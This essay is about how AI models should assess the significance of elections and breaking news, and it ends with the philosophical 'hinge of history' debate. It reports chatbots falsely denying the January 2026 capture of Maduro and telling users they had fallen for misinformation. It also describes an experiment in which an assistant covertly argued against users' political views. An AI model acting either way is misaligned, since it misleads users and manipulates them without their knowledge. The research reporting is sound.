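An election's importance can depend partly on later events. The Bulwark article describes the 2000 election as a contest between two centrists. It says the attacks of September 11, 2001 made the election significant, but that it isn't clear how Al Gore would have responded to them. An assistant estimating the election's importance in October 2000 could not have taken those attacks into account.

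### Should an assistant give a verdict at all?

A model could present all this history and then decline to say whether this election is the one. There are serious arguments for declining.

The claim is a campaign tool. Ann Crigler, a political scientist quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said that its purpose is "to mobilize voters". Gallup found a correlation of 0.98 between turnout and the share of voters who thought the election mattered more than earlier ones. The correlation is based on only six elections, and both numbers jumped in 2004, so it doesn't show that the belief causes people to vote. But an assistant that tells users the stakes are enormous may be helping a campaign mobilize them.

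It would also do so for more people than any columnist can reach. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters were using AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to help keep a Republican out of the top two in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman.

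Such requests are a small share of use. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) reports that about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May were about politics, and that 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. In states with a primary in May, the share of political conversations rose by about a fifth. Anthropic found that 0.51% of conversations in the last week of September were about elections and voting, and 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Neither source counted questions about how important an election is.

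### What the persuasion experiments found

The third argument for reticence is that chatbots can change people's political views. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average political advertisement does. About a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation.

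*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that talking with a model changed British adults' views on political issues 41% to 52% more than reading a fixed message written by the same model.

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them then had a single conversation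 in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and for the monthly payment it was indistinguishable. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw an argument about basic income, because the subject never came up. Those who did usually got a couple of sentences in the middle of something else. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the covert method, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. Among people whose assistant had an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely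 people's answers are spread), still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

None of these experiments tested the effect of telling someone that an election is historic, and all the persuasive chatbots were instructed to persuade. A sentence or two of honest assessment is similar in length to the covert condition, which suggests a small effect. But I would not rely on that estimate, because a user who asks about an election has raised the subject herself, and Velez and colleagues think that is when a chatbot has its best chance to persuade.

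The experiments also weaken the case for reticence in one respect. In Lin's study, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion, and explicit calls to vote were less persuasive. An assistant that lists five alarming facts about one party can still sway users without giving a verdict, so choosing facts in a balanced way protects them better than withholding the verdict does.

### Why silence isn't neutral

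A user who asks whether politicians say this about every election is asking a historical question that has a good answer. An assistant that replies that importance is subjective, or that it can't comment on elections, withholds the record and the arithmetic that the user could use. Such a reply is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier position that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is itself an agenda.

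Playing down the stakes also has a partisan tilt. The party out of power more often claims that an election is the most important of our lifetime, so an assistant that always answers "they say that every time" will tend to help the party in power. In some years that answer will also be badly wrong. People had said the same in 1856, but a voter who was reassured by that in October 1860 would have been misled about the most dangerous election the country has held.

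I think an assistant should separate how important an election is from who ought to win. It can estimate the first, with its reasons, and leave the second to the user. The two are hardest to separate when one side threatens later elections. The assistant should then report what the candidate said or did, explain that this raises the stakes, and apply the same standard to the other party. Being even-handed means treating opposing views with equal depth and care, even if that leads to different conclusions about each.

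Because of its knowledge cutoff, the model will usually need a web search to answer this question. Anthropic (2026) tested whether election questions trigger a search, using more than 600 prompts about the midterms. The model should search for candidates' statements, polls and the powers of each office, since a search for "most important election" will mostly return claims that this election is the most important.

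### A specimen answer

For example, a 60-year-old American might ask in late October 2026 whether the upcoming midterms are really the most important of her lifetime, or whether people always say that.

> This probably isn't the most important election of your lifetime, though it could be. People say that about almost every election, and both parties are saying it now, so I wouldn't read much into the claim. You've lived through about 15 midterms. If the stakes had stayed level, there'd be a 1 in 15 chance that this one was the most important so far. I'd go a little higher, maybe 1 in 10, because the parties are much further apart than when you were young. If you include presidential elections, I'd go lower, since a midterm can't replace the president. The result will affect how much Congress restrains the president for two years, and many states are choosing officials who will help run the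 2028 election, but most midterms have similar stakes. I'd change my mind if candidates for those offices were refusing to accept results they didn't like. If your health cover or a relative's visa depends on the result, this may be the most important election for you. I can check what the candidates in your state have said about accepting results, and give you each party's best case for why this vote matters.

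The first paragraph answers the question and gives the slogan about as much weight as it deserves, without suggesting that she was foolish to repeat it. She can see that the estimate starts at 1 in 15, and she can disagree with the step up to 1 in 10, which assumes a trend close to the 10% row of the raffle table. The mention of presidential elections shows her that the number depends on the reference class.

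In the third paragraph, the assistant doesn't count ordinary features of a midterm as evidence that this election is special. It then names something that would change its estimate and offers to look for it. It doesn't volunteer either party's argument, but it will give her both if she asks. Bias tests like those that OpenAI and Anthropic run could check this part by swapping the parties. A Republican who refuses to accept a result should raise the estimate as much as a Democrat who does the same. The last paragraph is there because she may have been asking about her own life.

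## When a model denied an extraordinary event that had happened: Venezuela, January 2026

An assistant can judge an event's importance only if it knows the event happened. On January 3, 2026, two widely used AI services did not know that US forces had raided Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flown them out of the country. Donald Trump announced the operation that morning.

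Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of the first three because most people use those. Perplexity is a search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces much of Wired's report.

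ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and that Maduro was still in power. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question. Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot had not made this mistake. Those two must have searched the web, because the raid was only hours old and could not have been in any model's training data.

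Both services also offered explanations for the user's supposed mistake. ChatGPT suggested that the user had mixed up real events, and blamed sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people confusing sanctions or criminal charges with military action. Perplexity suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". These explanations could be given for any surprising question, and neither service had evidence that they applied to this one. Someone who had read the news correctly was told that they had fallen for misinformation, which was both wrong and insulting.

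### Old training data or a missed search?

Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour and blamed the models' knowledge cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search.

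Searching takes time and money, so chatbots don't do it for every message. Companies use automated systems to determine when to search, based on a message's wording and context, but don't disclose how those systems work. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it. The Tow Center called such failures a product defect, since these companies advertise live search as the solution to outdated training data.

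The diagnosis seems right, though one later trial isn't enough to establish why ChatGPT's decision changed. Marcus found it answering correctly a couple of hours after Wired's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched that particular problem. A system that reacts to a surge of news coverage, or whose decisions vary between attempts, would produce the same pattern. Under all three explanations, ChatGPT's training data was no newer when it answered correctly.

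The Tow Center was too generous in calling Perplexity's answer technically accurate because Perplexity had dated its information to late 2025. Perplexity gave that date only for its statement that Maduro remained president. Its statement that there had been no invasion was undated and false.

### What the question itself is evidence of

If a model has no record of a US raid on Caracas in 2015, that is excellent evidence that there wasn't one. The lack of any record of a raid in 2026 is no evidence at all, because a model whose data ends in 2024 would have no record of it either way. In the terms of Bayes's rule, the likelihood ratio is exactly one. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), which tests how models weigh their memory against retrieved documents, applies the same reasoning: for events after the cutoff, sticking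 to a prior belief isn't reliable fact-checking. (Stale memory also leads models to underestimate recent progress in AI.)

The user's question, by contrast, is evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the US capturing Venezuela's president on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The relevant prior is the chance that it happened at some point in the roughly 460 days between the end of ChatGPT's data and Wired's test, which is about 0.46%. The daily chance sounds low enough to justify a denial, but the user didn't say that the capture happened on the day of the test.

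People are much more likely to ask why the US captured Maduro if it has than if it hasn't, though some do ask about things that never happened because they are joking, testing the model or repeating a rumour. If 1 message in 10,000 contains this question when the event is real and 1 in a million when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 100.

| Likelihood ratio of the question | Probability if the event could only have happened today | Probability if it could have happened at any time since the cutoff |
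| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 82% |

The middle column applies if a model overlooks its training cutoff and treats its knowledge as complete up to yesterday, and the right-hand column applies if it takes the cutoff into account. The ratio of 10 might suit a day when a false rumour is spreading, since many people would then ask about something that never happened.

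None of these figures justifies simply believing the user either. At 32%, a model that went straight to explaining why the US had done it would be explaining a fictional event about two times in three. Suppose a search finds several independent reports 99% of the time if the event is real and 2% of the time if it isn't. Finding them raises the probability from 32% to about 96%, and finding nothing lowers it to about 0.5%. If the search finds nothing, "I searched and found no sign of this" is a fair answer.

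Whether to search also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If denying a real event is 100 times as bad as making a user wait for an unnecessary search, searching is worthwhile whenever the probability that the event happened is above about 1%. Every figure in the right-hand column is above that threshold.

Searching also works unusually well for checking extraordinary events. Every news outlet covers the capture of a president, so finding no reports of one is strong evidence that it didn't happen, much stronger than finding no reports of a village council's decision. The exception is the first few minutes, before anyone has published. Accurate reports were already available by the time Wired asked.

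### False pictures of a true event

A model that searched that morning would also have found fake images. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes viral pictures of guards escorting Maduro across an airfield, which spread before the US government released any official image of him in custody. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, traced one fake to an Instagram account that boasted of 7.6 million views on Facebook. Another fake added Maduro's head, much too large for the body, to a 2022 photograph of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Medvedchuk in handcuffs.

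The right answer that morning was therefore that the event was real but many of the pictures were fake. A model could go wrong by accepting the pictures along with the event, or by taking a fake picture as proof that the whole story was a hoax. People forge pictures of big events that really happened, so a forged picture is weak evidence about whether the event happened.

In 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found chatbots both accepting fakes and denying things that were true. From February, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims they were checking, and in five months they found 39 major errors. In most cases, a chatbot accepted a fake, such as an AI-generated picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission. But one Gemini model said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, and Grok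 denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York while correcting a different mistake about him.

Full Fact didn't say how many answers it had checked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. Google objected that some of the models were out of date, and OpenAI objected that the test used a developer channel instead of ordinary ChatGPT.

### How often chatbots repeat false news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, does publish rates. It regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared two audits of ten chatbots:

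| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Did neither | 51% | 65% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and it makes the headline look less bleak. As chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer, they gave 17 more false answers per hundred, but also 14 more that neither repeated the falsehood nor declined. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reported that the changes had made chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts. In effect, 17 falsehoods and 14 other answers replaced 31 refusals. Assuming those 14 did no harm, the change was an improvement only if a refusal does more than about 55% as much harm as a falsehood, which it might for a user asking about a real emergency.

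Later figures are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The tests used different claims, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so the figures don't establish a trend.

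Half of NPR's questions assumed the falsehood was true. For example, Russia had shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots corrected the premise. Wired's question about Maduro has the same form, but its premise was true. Training a model to be more sceptical of confident premises would help it answer the monastery question but hurt its answer to the Maduro one, and training it to be more trusting would have the opposite effect.

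Subtler falsehoods are harder to catch. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, who questioned six chatbots about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. On ordinary multiple-choice questions about US and Canadian news, four leading models scored between 88% and 96%. When the researchers added one false detail to each question, the scores fell to between 19% and 70%. Noticing the falsehood didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

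In the main test, over 70% of the errors came from finding no relevant source or answering from the wrong one. When a model found the right source, it almost always read it correctly. That fits the Tow Center's view that the weak point is getting the evidence.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search made models more accurate on questions that had an answer but worse at declining to answer those that didn't, including questions with false premises. They declined more often when the search results contained explicit evidence against the premise. A model investigating a surprising claim should therefore look for denials and fact-checks as well as reports that repeat the claim.

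### Do models search when they should?

Developers have begun to measure how often models search the web. In Anthropic's April 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of the 600-odd midterm prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%.

The three sample prompts that Anthropic published all mention the year 2026, which makes the test easier than it looks. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested commercial models on 200 questions about news from after their cutoffs and 200 on general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. The average conceals a large difference in how often models searched when a news question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent":

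| Model | With a time cue | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Wired's question had no time cue. A user who has just seen the news has no reason to add the date, so the most urgent questions may be among those least likely to trigger a search. Mistral Small often chose "not enough information" without using the search tool that could have supplied it. The study is small and preliminary. It ran each question only once, and most models, though not GPT-5 mini, had instructions to search only for current or obscure facts. Still, a search test for surprising events should include questions with no date.

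Products also differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested several systems on the same 1,000 prompts and found that GPT searched on 14% of them and Claude on 83%. Many of those prompts may not have needed a search, so the higher figure isn't necessarily better.

Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an October test of seven chatbots by the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy. About 14% of their answers on how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, even though Anthropic had measured high search rates in April. The two tests used different questions and perhaps different models, and Anthropic disputed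 parts of the findings. But a developer that measures only how often its model searches will miss such errors.

When a model has no search tool, or the user has switched search off, it should admit that it can't know. Models vary widely in how often they do this. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that without search, models chose "not enough information" on 43% to 77% of the news questions. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found refusal rates from 13% to 99% on questions about events after the cutoff. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

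### Two specimen answers

Suppose that on the morning of January 3 a user asks, "Why did the US invade Venezuela and capture Maduro? Is this as big as it feels?" A model with web search should look first and then answer both parts:

> US forces captured Maduro and his wife in Caracas, and President Trump announced it this morning. Maduro faces drug-trafficking and weapons charges in the US. Other governments have condemned the raid, and I can go through the arguments about whether it was legal. It's a big event by most standards. The closest precedent that I know of is Panama, where US forces captured Manuel Noriega in January 1990. How much the raid changes Venezuela depends on who governs next. If Maduro's allies are still in charge in a few months, the raid may have changed less than it seems to today. Fake pictures of him in custody are already spreading, so any you see may not be real.

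A model without search can't confirm the event, but it can still help:

> I can't tell whether this has happened, because my training data ends in September 2024 and I can't search the web here. At that point Maduro was president and was wanted in the US on drug charges. Seizing a foreign leader would be very unusual, but the US did it in Panama in 1990, so I wouldn't rule it out. You should be able to check this on any major news site. If it's true, it's a big event, and if you paste in a report, I can help you work out what it might lead to.

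## Are we living at the most influential time in history?

A user who asks whether this is "the moment that decides how everything turns out" is asking something close to whether people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than anyone before or after them. A web search can't settle that, though it could settle whether US forces had captured Maduro. Philosophers have debated the question in detail since 2019, often with numbers, and the best-known sceptic has since partly changed his mind.

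The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he went further, writing that "we live during the hinge of history." His reasons were that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit asserted this view in his books without arguing for it.

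### What "influential" means

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and time), came to the claim by asking whether someone who wants to help people in the far future should spend her money now or invest it for her successors to spend. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and that delay hardly matters if civilisation may last for billions of years. She should therefore invest, unless she can do something now that her successors won't be able to do.

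MacAskill defined a time's influence as how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. (Expected good is the good in each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability.) His version of the hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

A time can be pivotal without being influential in this sense. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the forum post that started the debate, MacAskill (2019) imagines a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape humanity's whole future but could not have known it. Her time was pivotal, but she had little influence because she couldn't use the chance. He also notes that the 20th century could have been a bigger deal than the 17th and still have offered each altruist less influence, because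 five times as many people were alive.

### Two stories that put the hinge here

One story is that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and engineered pathogens will add to the danger. Within a few centuries, people will either become wise enough to control these technologies or spread to other planets, and the danger will pass.

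This makes the present a hinge only if the risk is high now and will be lower later, and if people today can reduce it. If the risk keeps rising, later generations will have more at stake. If it stays at, say, 10% a century forever, humanity can expect only about ten more centuries, so there is no vast future to protect.

The other story is about value lock-in, the point at which some group can make its values last indefinitely. MacAskill associates it with Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. They think an AI that can improve itself might, within days or weeks, become more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of whoever controlled it, would then determine what happened afterwards. *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays that also expects advanced AI to transform the world, is more guarded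 and argues that this century "could be" the most important ever.

### The argument from priors

MacAskill's main objection starts from the probability that we are unusually influential, before considering any evidence about weapons or AI. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone who ever lives. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot's starting probability of being one of its 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our starting probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, it is 1 in 100 million.

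Suppose civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential. The prior odds that it is ours are 1 to 9,999, so reaching even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,999.

| Likelihood ratio | What it corresponds to | Probability that this century is the most influential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A good medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance | 0.03% |
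| 100 | What statisticians conventionally call decisive | 1% |
| 1,000 | Ten times stronger than that | 9% |
| 9,999 | | 50% |

The arguments for both stories are informal and mostly about events that haven't happened, so MacAskill doubted that they justify a ratio in the thousands. His forum post also gives a way to cap the ratio. If the real hinge would certainly look like one to the people living through it, the ratio depends only on how often an ordinary century would look like one too. The rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars might all have looked like hinges at the time. If only one of the past hundred centuries wrongly looked like the hinge, the ratio is about 100. If five did, it is about 20, and the probability in the table's example is 0.2%.

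One of his examples is Li Si, a philosopher who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states and called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si was right that the opportunity was very large, but ranking it above every other moment in 10,000 ages was a much bolder claim.

MacAskill supported the general point that people misjudge what will prove important only with what he called anecdotes, such as exaggerated fears about trains and bicycles. The study of diplomatic cables is better evidence, but it covers only messages and the events behind them, and people who misjudge the importance of those may not misjudge the importance of whole centuries.

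MacAskill also thinks the claim is "fishy", which is different from unlikely. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but perfect order would make people doubt that the pack had been shuffled, because an unshuffled pack would explain it so well. Bad reasoning would also easily explain why someone concludes that she lives at the most influential time ever. The present is vivid, and people who want action on extinction risk (MacAskill includes himself) have a motive to overstate its importance.

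MacAskill also found strong reasons to raise the estimate. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single person can reach almost everyone. The world economy is small compared with what it may become, so a given amount of money is an unusually large share of the total. Growth is also unusually fast, and it can't stay this fast for long. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10^19 of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. But these facts will probably be just as true in the 23rd century, so they favour the next few thousand years rather than this century in particular. In 2019 MacAskill settled on an estimate between 0.1% and 1%, a range he described as "very made-up and very unstable".

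### Is every century equally likely?

In the discussion under the post, the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on extinction risk, replied that the argument depended mostly on its prior and that the prior was wrong. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, so if it happens early it can't happen later. Suppose the chance is 10% in every century that humanity reaches without either having happened. Then the chance that the event comes in the first century is 10%, in the second 9%, and in the tenth about 4%. The event is more likely to come in an early century than a late one, even though nothing else about the early centuries is special.

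Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event when its chance per period is unknown. After n periods without the event, the rule puts the chance for the next period at 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002. Ord preferred to count lives, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. That gives about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on very low and very high chances.

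Here is what each prior does with a likelihood ratio of 100:

| Prior | This century's chance | Ratio needed for even odds | Probability after a ratio of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0.01% |
| Uniform over 10,000 centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Laplace, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 2,001 | 5% |
| Jeffreys, counting lives | 1 in 40 | 39 | 72% |
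| Laplace, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 19 | 84% |

Two people who accept exactly the same evidence can therefore end up at 1% and 84%.

MacAskill replied that he and Ord were setting priors for different claims. Ord's claim was that a decisive event happens this century. MacAskill's was that this is the most influential time in history, and he knew how often that occurs because every history has exactly one such time. Laplace's rule works poorly for superlatives. Under it, the first person ever to live would have to think it 50% likely that she was the strongest person of all time, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a history of just three people, the rule gives a 75% chance that one of them is the most influential, when the chance must be 100%. The rule's result also depends on when the counting starts. If it starts with the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries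 ago, the chance for the next century is about 22%.

Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for strength or beauty, but he would use it where an early event rules out later ones. He also thought the uniform prior implied too much. A century that ended humanity would be a plausible candidate for the most influential, so a prior that almost entirely rules out our living at the most influential time also nearly rules out extinction and lock-in over the next century, before we consider any evidence about weapons or machines.

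Applied century by century, however, Ord's own prior, Laplace's rule, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that nothing decisive would have happened by now. Ord conceded that this reflects poorly on the rule. The uniform prior over 10,000 centuries, by contrast, made 2,000 quiet centuries 80% likely. Someone who starts with 50% confidence in each prior would have only about 0.06% confidence in Laplace's rule after taking those quiet centuries into account. Ord had suggested that a mixture of priors would favour his side, but he accepted that updating it this way might reduce or remove the effect.

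But the uneventful centuries are weak evidence if nobody living in them could have caused human extinction or locked in humanity's values forever. Nobody in 1300, for example, had the technology to do either. Carl Shulman, another participant, suggested spreading the probability over levels of technology more than over calendar years. That seems better than either of the earlier methods, and it turns much of the argument about priors into a factual one about how likely extinction and lock-in are once the technology for them exists, and how close that technology is.

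Shulman also argued that influence should fall sharply in the long run. Later populations may be far larger, which leaves each person a smaller share of the whole, and the future may already be settled by then. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the future becomes settled, the chance that it is still open after 5,000 years is under 1%. MacAskill called this comment "really important". A long-run decline doesn't mean that influence peaks now, however. Shulman thought that 1960 was quite plausibly a better year than 2019 for one extra altruist to work on long-run risks, because so few others were working on them then.

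In his later chapter, MacAskill called Ord's proposal a red herring. He agreed that people at earlier times are more likely to be influential, but wanted to count the reasons for this as evidence rather than change the prior. He had already said in the discussion that the choice between these methods makes little difference. That is probably right, provided that nobody quotes the uniform prior as the final answer.

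### If the future might be short

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objected that MacAskill was assessing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit meant a time when humanity's survival is especially uncertain. MacAskill's version assumes an astronomical number of future people, so if we knew it was true, we would know that humanity would survive, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

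Andreas Mogensen's repair is to say that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of extinction. But then the prior is no longer tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 10,000 centuries remain, counting this one. The expected number is about 9,000, and it is tempting to conclude that this century has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being the most influential of those remaining. The correct method is to average the chances:

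10% × 1 + 90% × 1/10,000 ≈ 10%

In symbols, the prior is E(1/N), the average of one over the number of centuries, and not 1/E(N), one over the average number.

Almost all of this 10% comes from the case where no later century exists, which makes this century the most influential by default. If the future is long, this century's chance is still 1 in 10,000. But people now may be deciding whether the future is long. If the 10% risk is real and they can reduce it, they have an urgent reason to act even if MacAskill's version of the hinge claim is almost certainly false.

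### Will later people know better?

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that influence has risen as knowledge has grown. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms and that women and people of other races counted for less. She didn't know about asteroid strikes and could have done nothing about them. If she had wanted to help the far future, she would have done best to leave her money to us. Even in 1970, nobody had thought of nuclear winter. Since knowledge should keep growing, people in 2300 should be able to do more good with a unit of resources than we can.

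Mogensen found the distinction between spending and investing too unclear to support this. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count shaping a society's lasting religious values as direct spending. The natural rule would be that investing means using resources for the sake of distant benefits. But by that rule, everything someone does for the far future is an investment, so there is no choice to make between spending and investing.

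He also thinks the argument is based on the wrong quantity. Suppose that in 1600 a unit of resources could do 1 unit of good whether someone spent or invested it, and that today it can do 10 either way. Direct spending would have become more effective, as MacAskill says it has, but that would be no reason to invest today. The decision depends on the difference between the two options, and MacAskill doesn't show that this difference has shifted in favour of investing.

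The comparison with 1600 also assumes that morals improve over time. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* raises the possibility that they change without improving, and that recent centuries look better to us because they resemble our own. Someone who believes this has less reason to leave her money to people in 2300. The induction is still a reason for caution, because anyone trying to steer the far future today is probably making mistakes that will look as bad as witch hunts do now.

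### What MacAskill has written since

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he cofounded, MacAskill said that he now gives more weight to reasoning about how particular trends work, and less to the thought that we could be living at any time. He had been informally comparing the two approaches for years, and said that people who followed the details had done better at predicting the spread of Covid, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He added that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his new views.

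This is a reasonable ground for changing one's mind about AI, but weaker support for a claim about all of history. MacAskill kept no formal score, and he was recalling successes. Those successes were also forecasts over months or years, which events soon tested, and nobody has a track record of ranking centuries by influence.

He argues more specifically that investment is taking AI from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. That makes the next five or ten years "a special time" for progress towards human-level AI. This is a much weaker claim than saying we live at the most influential time ever.

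*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives his new estimate, published through Forethought, the research organisation where he now works. He expects the variance in the future's value (how far apart the good and bad possibilities are) to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of something other than extinction or an AI takeover. He describes a dominant country that builds an AI to enforce its constitution, stores copies in several places, and checks each new version against the original. Rulers who don't age and citizens designed to agree with them could also make values last, as could dividing up other star systems, if defending one is much easier than attacking it.

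If this century settles a third of what is now open, at most two later centuries could each settle as much. This century would then rank in the top three from now on, which is far from the 2019 estimate of 0.1% to 1%. The two estimates measure different things, because a century can settle a great deal and still leave each person in it with little influence. Even so, it is out of date to cite MacAskill as the philosopher who thinks we aren't at the hinge of history.

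The same essay argues that human extinction may be less final than it seems. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He gives around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if nothing from Earth did. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) also argues that people can shape the long-term future through the lock-in of values, institutions and power, as well as by preventing catastrophe.

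The debate about when to spend has also moved to a shorter timescale. In 2019 MacAskill was weighing the present against a future that might last billions of years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They conclude that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if automation is two to ten years away, while efforts to improve the future in other ways probably achieve most if it is more than ten years away.

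### The most influential, or one of the more influential?

Many people who say that we live at the hinge of history would be content with something weaker, and the weaker claim is far easier to support. Take 10,000 centuries again, and the same likelihood ratio of 100:

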